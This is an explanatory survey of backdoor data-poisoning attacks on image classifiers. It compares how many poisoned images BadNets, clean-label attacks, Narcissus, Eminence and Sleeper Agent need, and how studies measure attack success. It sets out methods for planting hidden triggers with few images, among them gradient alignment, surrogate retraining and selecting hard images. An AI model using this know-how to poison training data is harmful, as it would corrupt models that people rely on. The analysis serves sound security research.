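# Poisoning ratio and backdoor attack success in image classifiers

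## What poisoning ratio and attack success mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". It learns to do this from a large set of example pictures with known labels, rather than from rules written by its makers, so anyone who can tamper with those examples has some influence over the result. Security researchers call such tampering data poisoning. In a backdoor attack, which is one form of data poisoning, the trained classifier works normally on ordinary pictures but gives any picture that carries a chosen pattern the label the attacker picked.

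Since 2017, researchers have measured how much of the training data an attacker must control for a backdoor attack to work. Reported shares range from 10% of a set of handwritten digits to about 0.05% of ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. This roughly two-hundredfold difference is hard to interpret because the studies use datasets of very different sizes, divide by different totals and count success in different ways.

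### From labelled images to a backdoor

Most image classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which are functions with a great many adjustable numbers, or weights. Given an image, the network produces a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. Training sets the weights. A loss function assigns each training image a penalty, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and the training algorithm searches for weights that make the average penalty small. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, describe training in these terms. If $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the penalty on image number $i$ when the weights are $\theta$, then training on $n$ images looks for the $\theta$ that makes this average as small as possible:

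$$\frac{\ell_1(\theta) + \ell_2(\theta) + \dots + \ell_n(\theta)}{n}.$$

The usual training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, works through small random batches of images and adjusts the weights a little after each batch. Images the network gets wrong change the weights more than images it gets right.

The formula applies in the same way to honest and planted images. Suppose a few hundred training images have the same small square in one corner, all labelled "bird". The network can reduce its penalty by linking the square to "bird", and the link remains in the weights after training. That link is a backdoor, a behaviour planted in a model through training that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern. The pattern is called the trigger, and the class the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered images is the target class. The US standards agency NIST (2025) credits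 the first backdoor poisoning attack to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). *BadNets* included a traffic-sign classifier that classified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign.

A poisoned image is a training image that the attacker has altered or added. In BadNets, the poisoned images carry wrong labels, so a person inspecting the training set could notice them. In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image looks correctly labelled to a person. According to NIST, clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned images but make more realistic assumptions about what an attacker can do.

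### Who runs the training

Gu and colleagues considered outsourced training, in which a user without enough computing power sends a training set and a description of the network to an outside company, which returns the trained weights. The user does not fully trust the company, so they test the model on held-out images and accept it only if its accuracy reaches an agreed level. A dishonest trainer can add images to the training set, change the learning algorithm's settings, or set the weights by hand.

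Other attackers only supply data. Turner and colleagues let the attacker insert a limited number of images into the victim's training set, but generally assume that the attacker knows what kind of network the victim will train and how. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) assume the attacker knows neither. The attacker releases slightly altered images, for instance on social media, and the victim collects them and trains a network from random initialization.

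A data supplier can attack the model only through the poisoned images, and each additional image adds a chance of discovery. A dishonest trainer has much less reason to keep the number small. Turner and colleagues remark that the BadNets work assumed an attacker in charge of training, and so did not look closely at how many poisoned images the attack needs. The 10% figure from that work is therefore a share at which the attack succeeded, and gives little indication of the smallest share that would have been enough.

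### Three datasets

Nearly all the measurements come from three public collections. MNIST holds small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *THE MNIST DATABASE*). CIFAR-10 holds colour images, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

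The name ImageNet can refer to the full image collection or to a subset of it. The full collection had about 14.2 million images under 21,841 concepts in August 2014, according to Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Classification studies generally use the subset prepared for the annual ImageNet competition, which has 1,000 classes. Russakovsky and colleagues put the 2012 edition at 1,431,167 images, including those for validation and testing. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) reports that the training part has more than 1.2 million images, with more than 1,000 in each class.

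| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Training images per class | One class as a share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 10 | about 6,000 | about 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 10% |
| ImageNet (competition subset) | more than 1.2 million | 1,000 | more than 1,000 | about 0.1% |

### The poisoning ratio and the per-class ratio

Let $M$ be the poison count, meaning the absolute number of poisoned images in the training set. Let $N$ be the size of the whole training set and $N_c$ the number of training images in the target class. Two different fractions then appear in the literature:

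$$\text{poisoning ratio} = \frac{M}{N}, \qquad \text{per-class ratio} = \frac{M}{N_c}.$$

If the dataset has $K$ classes of equal size, then $N_c = N/K$, and the per-class ratio is

$$\frac{M}{N_c} = \frac{M}{N/K} = K \cdot \frac{M}{N}.$$

On CIFAR-10, 300 poisoned images are 0.6% of the training set (300/50,000). If all 300 belong to the target class, they are also 6% of that class (300/5,000). Confusing the two percentages produces an error of a factor of ten on CIFAR-10 and about a thousand on ImageNet.

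The mistake is easy to make because a single paper may use both. Turner and colleagues report the amount of poison in their own attack as 0.4%, 1.5%, 6%, 25% and 100% of the target class, or 20, 75, 300, 1,250 and 5,000 images. In an appendix, they repeat the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 and report the amount as a percentage of the entire dataset. Seventy-five images are therefore 1.5% in the body of the paper and 0.15% in the appendix. It is safer to read the number of poisoned images first, and comparing it with the reported percentage can also reveal errors. Souri and colleagues list a CIFAR-10 budget of 400 images as 0.6% of the training set, but 400 out of 50,000 is 0.8%.

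An attack that only alters images already in the target class cannot poison more images than the class contains, so $M \le N_c$, and with classes of equal size the poisoning ratio cannot exceed $1/K$. This limit is 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 0.1% on ImageNet. Turner and colleagues reach the CIFAR-10 limit when they poison all 5,000 images of a class. The main version of Sleeper Agent takes its poisoned images from the target class, so its ImageNet budget of 0.05%, a little over 600 images, is roughly half of that class's training images. A poisoning ratio of 10% on MNIST is 200 times higher, but it amounts to 6,000 images, which is only about ten times as many.

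The ceiling does not apply to every attack. A BadNets attacker can take images from any class and relabel them. Souri and colleagues also ran a variant that spreads its poisoned images over all classes. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) found that published backdoor studies had used poisoning ratios from 0.5% to 50%.

A smaller discrepancy comes from how poisoned images enter the training set. Turner and colleagues poison a share of the existing images, which leaves $N$ unchanged. Gu and colleagues copy a fraction $p$ of the training images, put the trigger on the copies and add them to the originals, so the poisoned share of the enlarged set is $p/(1+p)$. Adding 6,000 copies to MNIST gives 6,000/66,000, or 9.1%, while replacing 6,000 originals would give 10%. Abad and colleagues divide by the size of the original set, so by their definition the ratio is 10% either way. At $p$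 = 50%, adding gives 33% and replacing gives 50%. For 300 images on CIFAR-10, the figures are 0.596% and 0.6%, a difference no experiment could detect. Adding images also raises the $1/K$ ceiling, because the target class can grow.

### Three ways of counting success

The most common measure is the attack success rate. Turner and colleagues define it as

$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\, f_\theta(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \;\middle|\; y \neq y_{\text{target}} \,\right].$$

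Here $x$ is a test image not used in training, $y$ is its true label, $T(x)$ is the same image with the trigger applied, and $f_\theta$ is the trained model. The rate is the share of triggered test images, not already in the target class, that the model puts in the target class. Without the condition after the bar, which excludes images already in that class, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would score 10% on a balanced test set with ten classes, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class. Gu and colleagues present the same kind of information as the error on triggered images measured against the attacker's labels, so a low error means a successful attack.

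Sleeper Agent considers a narrower attack, in which the attacker wants triggered images from only one source class to be classified as the target class, for example dogs as cats. Souri and colleagues therefore test only on source-class images, so the condition $y \neq y_{\text{target}}$ above becomes $y = y_{\text{source}}$. They average over random pairs of source and target classes and warn that results vary greatly between pairs, partly because some classes contain large objects that dominate the image even with the trigger in place.

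Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, define the success rate as the share of trials, usually out of 100, in which the model puts one target image in the intended class. For each trial, they randomly pick a trained copy of the network, the target image and the training images to poison, then train a model on the poisoned data. This lets them test backdoors alongside poisoning attacks that target a single image without a trigger. The measure is coarse, since a rate of 50% over 100 trials has a standard error of five percentage points. They calculate the standard error as $\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the observed success rate and $n$ the number of trials.

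These measures can give very different numbers for the same model. If a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 classifier works on every dog image with the trigger and on no other class, its success rate on the source class is 100%. Under the definition of Turner and colleagues, which covers all nine non-target classes, the rate is about 11%. A curve combining one point from each kind of study would therefore show a steep change unrelated to the amount of poison.

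The trial measure is closely related to the others, since over many trials it approaches the average success across models and images drawn in the same way. But a result of 50% could mean that half the models have a perfect backdoor and the other half none, or that every model has a backdoor that works on half of all images. The difference matters to an attacker with one chance at one victim. Testing a single model on the 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images outside the target class measures its success rate very precisely, but doesn't show how the next training run would turn out. A curve of success against poisoning ratio therefore needs to use the same measure throughout, and preferably the same dataset and training procedure.

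### Why clean accuracy belongs beside the success rate

An attack success rate means little without the model's clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on images without the trigger. A classifier that labels every image "cat" has a perfect attack success rate for the target class "cat", but a clean accuracy of 10% on CIFAR-10. The user Gu and colleagues describe checks accuracy on held-back images and would reject this model. A backdoor is dangerous only if the model passes that check. Abad and colleagues pair the attack success rate with the drop in clean accuracy relative to a model trained on unpoisoned data.

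A model can still fail on a single class with little change in its overall accuracy. Turner and colleagues found no visible loss of accuracy from their attacks except when they poisoned every image of the target class. The model then relied entirely on the trigger to recognise that class and misclassified every clean image of it. Such a failure lowers overall accuracy by up to ten percentage points with ten classes, which is easy to notice, but by only about a tenth of a point with a thousand classes, which many users would not think worth investigating. Souri and colleagues partly address this problem in their CIFAR-10 experiments by reporting clean accuracy on the source class separately from accuracy on the whole test set.

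## Attacks that put the trigger in the training images

### BadNets and wrong labels

Suppose an attacker adds the trigger to a picture of a frog and labels the result "bird". The frog's features don't help the network predict this label, because thousands of similar training images are labeled "frog", and a network that treated green skin and long legs as signs of a bird would misclassify all of them. Only the trigger separates the poisoned frogs from the ordinary ones, so linking the trigger to "bird" is the easiest way to lower the loss on the poisoned images. Until the network makes that link, it keeps misclassifying these images, so they continue to have a large effect on the weights.

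Gu and colleagues tried this on MNIST with a small convolutional network, which scans an image with learned filters. Without an attack, it classified 99.5% of the digits correctly. Their triggers were a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom right corner. They checked that this corner is dark in all the clean images, so an ordinary digit could not set off the backdoor by accident. The dark corner also made the trigger about as easy to learn as a trigger can be.

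Using the single-pixel trigger, they trained networks to read one chosen digit as another, for all 90 possible pairs. The error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels, was at most 0.09%. Clean error rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. They also tried an all-to-all attack, in which the network should read every triggered digit as the next one up, so that a 3 becomes a 4. This is harder because the network has to recognise the digit as well as the trigger. The average error on triggered images was 0.56%, and clean error was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the unpoisoned network.

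Gu and colleagues then varied the share of poisoned images. A larger share lowered the error on triggered images but raised it on clean ones. They remark that the attack works even at 10%. Abad and colleagues list the ratios in the BadNets study as 10%, 30% and 50%, so 10% was the lowest ratio tried, and nobody had yet found a ratio at which the attack failed. In some runs, Gu and colleagues had to change the training settings to get the network to learn the poisoned data, which an attacker who only supplies images could not do.

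Later work on similar data has the same limitation. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) covers backdoors in simple classifiers, including linear support vector machines and random forests, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. Attack success was between 96.7% and 100% at every ratio tested, including 10% and 20%. Because success barely changed across these ratios, the results are little help in estimating how few poisoned images would have been enough.

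Turner and colleagues repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 using a ResNet, a standard deep convolutional network. They found it very effective with about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set. The ratio usually quoted for BadNets is almost 70 times higher and comes from an easier dataset.

The wrong labels make the attack easier to find. Turner and colleagues trained a separate classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set in which 100 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. The 300 images with the highest penalty included about 20 of the poisoned ones, so someone checking 0.6% of the data by eye would have seen about a fifth of them.

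*The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher requirement for BadNets, listing 7% as the minimum poisoning ratio at which it exceeds 90% success. On CIFAR-10, the paper's default dataset, that would be 3,500 images, nearly fifty times Turner's figure. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but differences in the trigger and the training procedure could explain much of it, as the experiments below suggest. The 7% figure is certainly not a general minimum.

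### Correctly labelled images

The simplest clean-label attack, which puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, works poorly. A network can classify a picture of a bird from its wings and beak, so learning the trigger does little to reduce the training loss. When Turner and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class this way (1,250 images), the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes.

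Their solution was to make the poisoned images harder to classify from their ordinary content, while keeping them recognisable to a person. In the more effective version, they used a separately trained classifier to compute a small change to each image. If $\ell(x', y)$ is that classifier's penalty on image $x'$ with the correct label $y$, the altered image is

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon} \ell(x', y).$$

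The altered image is the one within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original $x$ that is hardest for this classifier to label correctly. The attacker then adds the trigger and leaves the label unchanged. Because the altered image of a bird contains misleading features, the trigger becomes a more reliable sign of the label "bird" than the rest of the image.

Turner and colleagues tested this explanation by tracking the penalty on 300 poisoned car images during training. With the trigger in place, the penalty was as low as on clean images, and often lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the penalty stayed high until the end of training, which showed that the network was classifying these cars almost entirely by the trigger.

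The table gives a result for each amount they tested.

| Poisoned images | Per-class ratio | Poisoning ratio | Result on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.04% | Adding only a trigger is ineffective |
| 75 | 1.5% | 0.15% | With harder images, over 50% success for half the target classes |
| 300 | 6% | 0.6% | With harder images, the attack works even with a faint trigger |
| 1,250 | 25% | 2.5% | Adding only a trigger exceeds 50% success for one class |
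| 5,000 | 100% | 10% | The model misclassifies clean images of the target class |

The result for 75 images comes from training with a fully visible trigger and without data augmentation, a common practice in which the classifier trains on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images. It also depends on how much the attacker may alter each image. Larger changes made the attack succeed more often but made the labels less believable, so Turner and colleagues chose a limit at which every image they inspected still matched its label.

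They also tried using a generative model, a network that produces images, to blend each picture slightly towards another class. This was less effective, perhaps because the blended pictures were blurry. A network can learn to use the trigger when a picture has no clear content, yet ignore it when a sharp test image shows something else. Consistent with this explanation, adding a little random noise to the poisoned images usually strengthened the attack, while adding a lot weakened it.

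A black-and-white square in the corner of an image is easy to notice, so Turner and colleagues tested fainter versions with "dog" as the target class. The fainter triggers no longer worked with 75 poisoned images but did with 300. The attacker can also train with a faint trigger and use a stronger one at test time, when nobody may be inspecting the images. Whenever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, switching to the fully visible one raised success to nearly 100%. A model can therefore have learned the backdoor quite well even if the faint trigger has a low success rate.

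Data augmentation had an even larger effect. Flipping an image moves a corner trigger to the other side, and cropping can cut part of it off. In tests with "frog" as the target class, augmentation made the one-corner trigger essentially useless. When Turner and colleagues copied the trigger into all four corners, augmentation raised the success rate instead. They suggest that augmentation makes the whole classification task harder, so the network relies more on the trigger. With the faint four-corner trigger and augmentation, the attack needed at least 300 images across the target classes.

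*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports much lower success rates. A clean-label attack abbreviated CL, probably Turner's, reached only 1.78% success when 10% of the target class was poisoned, which would be 500 images on CIFAR-10. SIG, a clean-label attack that uses a wave pattern as its trigger, reached 48.18% at the same per-class ratio. The researchers raised the ratio to 50% of the class to get attacks strong enough to defend against. Augmentation acting on a corner trigger might explain CL's failure, but the result at least shows that poisoning 300 images does not guarantee success.

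Poisoning reduced clean accuracy on the target class only when it covered all 5,000 of the class's images, which left the network no clean example of that class to learn from. With fewer poisoned images, clean accuracy stayed at about 92% with augmentation and 87% without.

### The choice of trigger

These results suggest that a poisoning ratio means little without a description of the trigger. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested this directly in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* by holding the amount of poison fixed. They adapted networks already trained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10 or to a set of about 4,200 flower photographs. The poisoned images were mislabelled and made up 10% of the target class, or about 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data.

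On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, a faint wave pattern across the whole picture succeeded 90% of the time. A black square in a fixed place reached 74%, and the same square in random places reached 61%. A pattern built from directions in which the dataset varies little reached 55% on ResNet-50 but only 6% on NasNet. The order changed on the flower photographs, where the square reached 75% with ResNet-50 and the wave only 24%.

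Truong and colleagues also varied the amount of poison, using NasNet with "truck" as the target class. The wave pattern was extremely effective with only 2% of the class poisoned. They trained on roughly 60% of CIFAR-10, so 2% of the class is about 60 images, close to the 75 in Turner's reproduction of BadNets. The randomly placed square had only middling success, even at ratios they considered impractically high.

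Attack success also depended on which classes the mislabelled images came from. With the wave trigger and ResNet-50, success on CIFAR-10 was 97% when the images came from all the other classes and 58% when the same number came from a single class. Truong and colleagues think the network learns the trigger better when it appears on many kinds of object. That is plausible, because a network trained with the trigger only on frogs could learn to label frogs with the trigger as trucks without learning to do the same for ships.

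Abad and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, training 11,120 backdoored models at poisoning ratios from 0.5% to 2%. Besides more elaborate attacks, they tested square triggers in three sizes, three colours and five positions. They concluded that trigger size matters more than the ratio. In one CIFAR-10 test at a ratio of 1%, the attack success rate on a ResNet rose from 40% to more than 90% when the side of the square grew from 6% to 8% of the image width (from about 8 pixels to 10 on their 128-pixel images).

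The best trigger position depended on the dataset. Small triggers worked better in the corners of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, but on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, they worked mainly in the middle. Colour could matter as much as size. With one network on CIFAR-10, at a poisoning ratio of 0.5%, a small black square succeeded about 10% of the time and a white one almost 90%. The two squares were in different corners, though Abad and colleagues saw little difference between corners in general.

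All of these models started from pretrained networks, and most of them kept most of their weights fixed, so the exact percentages may not hold for training from scratch. Still, a two-pixel change in the trigger changed attack success by about fifty points, which makes the disagreement between 0.15% and 7% for "BadNets" less surprising.

### The choice of images

Turner and colleagues altered images to make them harder to classify, but an attacker can also look for images that are already hard. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who supplies the images of only one class and knows nothing about the victim's network or the other classes. The attacker runs the images through a publicly available pretrained network, which turns each one into a list of numbers describing its content. The attacker then puts the trigger on unusual images, whose lists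 are far from those of their nearest neighbours in the class.

The table gives the success of a plain BadNets trigger on correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, with a ResNet-18 as the victim's network.

| Poisoned images | Per-class ratio | Poisoning ratio | Random images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5% | 0.5% | 31% | 90% |
| 500 | 10% | 1% | 45% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 2% | 78% | 99% |

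Poisoning 250 well-chosen images worked better than poisoning 1,000 chosen at random. Selection helped less on the older VGG-19 network, where it raised attack success with 250 images from 63% to 83%.

The values in the random column are also much higher than Turner's baseline would suggest, since that attack mostly failed even with 1,250 images. Nguyen and colleagues attacked a single target class, while Turner and colleagues tried all ten and found one that passed 50%. Part of the difference could come from an unusually easy target class, or from the different networks and triggers.

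Selecting which images to poison did not make the attack reliable on every dataset. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, the BadNets trigger succeeded about 6% of the time with random images, and the best selection method reached only 21% even with 20% of the class poisoned. On TinyImageNet, *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports 17% success when half of the target class was poisoned with a clean-label BadNets trigger, and about 32% when hard images were chosen. Half of one class is only 0.25% of that training set, but this is still a higher ratio than the one at which mislabelled images worked well on CIFAR-10.

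### Attacks with 25 images or fewer

Most recent attacks that use very few poisoned images rely on a computed trigger instead of a simple square. Narcissus, a clean-label attack, optimises its trigger using images of the target class. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 25 poisoned images, or 0.05% of the training set. Averaged over three runs, the attack success rate was 56% when the images to poison were chosen at random, 90% when hard images were chosen and 13% when easy ones were chosen. Feng and colleagues list 0.05% as enough for Narcissus to exceed 90% success, but the result for random images contradicts this.

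Feng and colleagues went lower still with their own attack, Eminence. They compute a faint pattern covering the whole picture, chosen so that very different images look similar to a network once they carry it. The aim is to move all triggered images into a sparsely populated region between the classes, where few clean training images hold the decision in place. A handful of poisoned images can then assign that region to the target class. In their analysis, the share of the region that remains outside the target class shrinks exponentially with the poison count $k$:

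$$\xi = O(e^{-k}).$$

This describes how quickly the failure rate should fall, but without the constants it cannot predict success for a particular $k$.

The experiments used a poisoning ratio of 0.01%, which is 5 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. When the attacker knew the victim's network, the success rate on a ResNet-18 was 99.4% with mislabelled images and 99.8% with correctly labelled ones. The attack also worked on transformer networks, although its success rate fell to 87% or 88% in the worst cases. The next best attack, Narcissus, reached 39% at the same ratio on CIFAR-10.

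There are two reasons for caution. A trigger designed to push images towards the boundary between classes might cause many errors even in an unpoisoned network, and the main results tables do not list how often this happens. Those tables also show clean accuracy on TinyImageNet falling by two to eight percentage points for the convolutional networks. About ten poisoned images are unlikely to cause such a loss, so something else in the training may have differed between the clean and poisoned models.

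*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding a single poisoned example to the training data can be enough to backdoor a model under certain conditions. The attacker treats an image as a vector, or list of numbers, and chooses a poison vector in a random direction. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to most of the data, so few clean examples counteract what the model learns along it. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of the same vector to a test image.

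The example has to be strong enough to make up for being alone. For a linear classifier, which bases its decision on a weighted sum of the inputs, the proof requires a poison vector of length

$$r > \tfrac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \tfrac{4}{C}}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $R$ is a limit on the length of any clean example, $\tau$ is a limit on how closely the clean examples line up with the poison direction, and $C$ is the weight on errors during training. When $n\tau R$ is large, the required length is close to $n\tau R$. If $\tau$ and $R$ stay the same, doubling the training set then roughly doubles the length the single example needs for the guarantee to hold.

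In the experiments, much weaker examples were enough. One poisoned example gave 100% success on linear classifiers and small fully connected networks. These models are simpler than the convolutional networks in the other studies, and the tasks were simpler too. The MNIST models separated odd digits from even ones after training on 1,000 images, and the CIFAR-10 models separated vehicles from animals after training on 50,000. One example is 0.1% of the MNIST training set and 0.002% of the CIFAR-10 training set, so a single example gave the same success rate at poisoning ratios that differ by a factor of fifty.

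On CIFAR-10, the poisoned example's vector norm was no greater than that of the largest clean image, but the trigger used at test time had a norm about four times that maximum. A trigger that large would obscure the image it was added to. Peinemann and colleagues leave detection to future work, and their result does not cover a ten-class convolutional network with a trigger that a person might overlook.

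## Attacks that hide the trigger from the training images

Every attack described so far puts the trigger on the poisoned images, where a careful inspector could find it. In a hidden-trigger attack, the poisoned images are correctly labelled, differ only slightly from ordinary photographs and do not contain the trigger. The attacker adds the trigger to an image only at test time.

Saha and colleagues published an early attack of this kind in 2020. They altered images of the target class until a pretrained network represented them nearly the same way as source-class images with the trigger. The attack worked only if the victim kept that pretrained network, because training from scratch produces different internal representations. Souri and colleagues designed Sleeper Agent for victims who train from scratch.

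### How Sleeper Agent works

Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify dogs as cats whenever a small coloured patch is in the picture. A BadNets attacker would train the model on patched dogs labelled "cat". Those images would move the weights in a direction given by the gradient of the loss, which lists how much the loss changes with each weight. Sleeper Agent instead slightly alters real cat images so that training on them moves the weights in nearly the same direction.

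Let $g_{\text{adv}}$ be the gradient of the average penalty on patched source-class images when their label is the target class. Let $g_{\text{train}}$ be the gradient of the average penalty on the poisoned images with their correct labels. The attack tries to minimise the alignment measure

$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \frac{g_{\text{train}} \cdot g_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{adv}}\rVert}.$$

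The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The measure is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The attacker lowers the measure by adjusting the pixels of the poisoned images, within a perturbation bound that is usually 16/255.

A single training step shows why alignment helps. If the step size is $\eta$, the weights move from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_{\text{train}}$, and the penalty the attacker cares about becomes approximately

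$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta - \eta g_{\text{train}}) \approx L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) - \eta \, g_{\text{train}} \cdot g_{\text{adv}}.$$

When the gradients are aligned, the last product is positive, so a routine training step on cat pictures also makes the model more likely to classify a patched dog as a cat. This holds for one small step from known weights. The victim takes many steps from random initial weights that the attacker has never seen, so the gradients have to stay aligned as the weights change.

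Souri and colleagues added two techniques for this purpose. The attacker computes the gradients on a surrogate, a stand-in network trained for the attack. A surrogate trained only on clean images poorly approximates a victim's model trained on poisoned ones, so the attacker periodically retrains it on the current poisoned images and then continues adjusting them. The attacker also poisons the images with the largest gradients, because the cosine does not measure a gradient's length, and two equally well-aligned images can move the weights by very different amounts.

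With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the attack success rate was 33.95% with neither retraining nor image selection, 59.42% with retraining alone, 63.49% with image selection alone and 85.27% with both. All four versions placed the patch at random positions. With the patch fixed in one corner and neither technique, the rate was only 19.25%. Using both techniques but increasing the rounds of retraining from four to eight made almost no difference (86.48%).

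### Poison count and success on CIFAR-10

In their main CIFAR-10 experiments, Souri and colleagues used a ResNet-18 as both surrogate and victim, each with a different random initialization. All the poisoned images came from the target class. Success rates are measured only on source-class images, and the ± figures are standard errors. The last column is the increase in success rate from the previous row divided by the number of images added.

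| Poisoned images | Poisoning ratio | Per-class ratio | Attack success rate | Percentage points gained per added image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 1% | 24.71% (±4.10) | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 2% | 49.76% (±6.21) | 0.50 |
| 250 | 0.5% | 5% | 72.48% (±5.24) | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.8% (printed as 0.6%) | 8% | 81.44% (±5.25) | 0.06 |
| 500 | 1% | 10% | 85.27% (±5.90) | 0.04 |

Success rises in proportion to the number of poisoned images up to 100, then more slowly. The final increase, from 400 to 500 images, is smaller than the standard error of either result, so it could be due to chance. Some flattening is unavoidable as success approaches 100%, but going from 250 to 500 images still cuts the failure rate by nearly half, from 27.5% to 14.7%.

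The patch rarely makes a clean model predict the target class, so even the 25% success rate with 50 poisoned images is due to the poisoning. Clean accuracy barely changed, from 92.31% for clean models to 92.16% with 500 poisoned images. On the source class, it fell from 92.36% to 91.50%.

These averages hide large differences between class pairs. Souri and colleagues warn that success ranges from nearly all patched images to very few. In one of their experiments with random patches, the mean over 24 runs was 82.05% with a standard error of 5.80 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points between runs ($5.80 \times \sqrt{24}$). At the main setting, the mean is 85.27%, but they note that the attack exceeds 95% in most trials, so a minority of much weaker runs must pull the average down. An attacker interested in one particular pair of classes could therefore do much better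 or much worse than the curve suggests.

### The 0.05% figure for ImageNet

On ImageNet, Souri and colleagues report that Sleeper Agent had a success rate of 44.00% (±6.73) against a ResNet-18 and 41.00% (±3.31) against a MobileNetV2, with a budget of 0.05% of the training images. This is the lowest poisoning ratio among the headline results for BadNets, Turner's attack and Sleeper Agent, but the image count behind it is uncertain.

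An appendix equates a poisoning ratio of 0.05% with 500 images and 0.025% with 250. These conversions would be right for a training set of one million images, but ImageNet's has about 1.28 million. A ratio of 0.05% would be about 640 images, so if the count of 500 is correct, the true ratio is about 0.039%.

The per-class ratio is far larger than the ratio for the whole dataset. An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training images, so 500 images from the target class are 38% of it, and 640 would be about half. An attacker might easily supply 0.04% of a large web collection, but supplying more than a third of its images of one kind of object would be much harder. With 250 images, or 19% of the class, success fell to 27.33%.

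Clean accuracy was 1.9 percentage points lower in the poisoned ResNet-18 models and 3.3 points lower in the poisoned MobileNetV2 models. Five hundred slightly altered images in more than a million are unlikely to have caused these drops. The clean models' accuracies have no error estimates, and the ImageNet attacks started from publicly distributed pretrained networks, so the clean and poisoned models may have been trained differently.

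### Large changes at the same ratio

The number of poisoned images explains only part of the variation in these experiments. Each row of the table compares results at a single stated poisoning ratio.

| What differs | Dataset and stated ratio | Lower success | Higher success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining the surrogate | ImageNet, 0.05% | 22.00% (none) | 44.00% (two rounds) |
| Width of the trigger patch | ImageNet, 0.05% | 38.00% (25 pixels) | 50.50% (45 pixels) |
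| Perturbation bound | CIFAR-10, 1% | 37.32% (8/255) | 85.27% (16/255) |
| Surrogate for a VGG11 victim | CIFAR-10, 1% | 31.96% (ResNet-18) | 75.15% (VGG11) |
| Classes that supply the poisoned images | CIFAR-10, 1% | 41.90% (all classes) | 85.27% (target class) |

Success rose steadily as the perturbation bound increased from 8/255 to 16/255, reaching 55.75% at 10/255 and 63.31% at 12/255. Halving the bound from 16/255 to 8/255 lowers success about as much as reducing the poison count from 500 to between 50 and 100. An attacker worried about human inspection can therefore choose between altering a few images heavily and altering many lightly.

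The attacker's knowledge of the victim's network matters about as much. Poisoned images made on a single surrogate network, a ResNet-18, succeeded 29.10% of the time against MobileNetV2 and 31.96% against VGG11. When the surrogate had the same design as the victim, the success rates rose to 72.92% and 75.15%, respectively. Using several surrogates of different designs recovered much of the loss, with an average success rate of 53.60% even when none of them matched the victim. Poisoned images made on VGG11 succeeded 57.47% of the time against ResNet-18, compared with 31.96% in the opposite direction.

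An attacker who takes poisoned images from all classes can poison more images than the target class contains, but each image is less effective. Poisoning 3% of CIFAR-10 this way (1,500 images) gave a success rate of 66.51%, compared with 72.48% for 250 images from the target class alone.

### Earlier attacks and defences

Souri and colleagues compared Sleeper Agent with Saha's hidden-trigger attack and Turner's clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. Each attack poisoned 1% of the training images and could change each pixel value by at most 16/255. All three used the same pairs of classes, and the victim models were trained from scratch. Averaged over three network architectures, Sleeper Agent succeeded 80.47% of the time, Saha's attack 4.09% and Turner's 3.66%.

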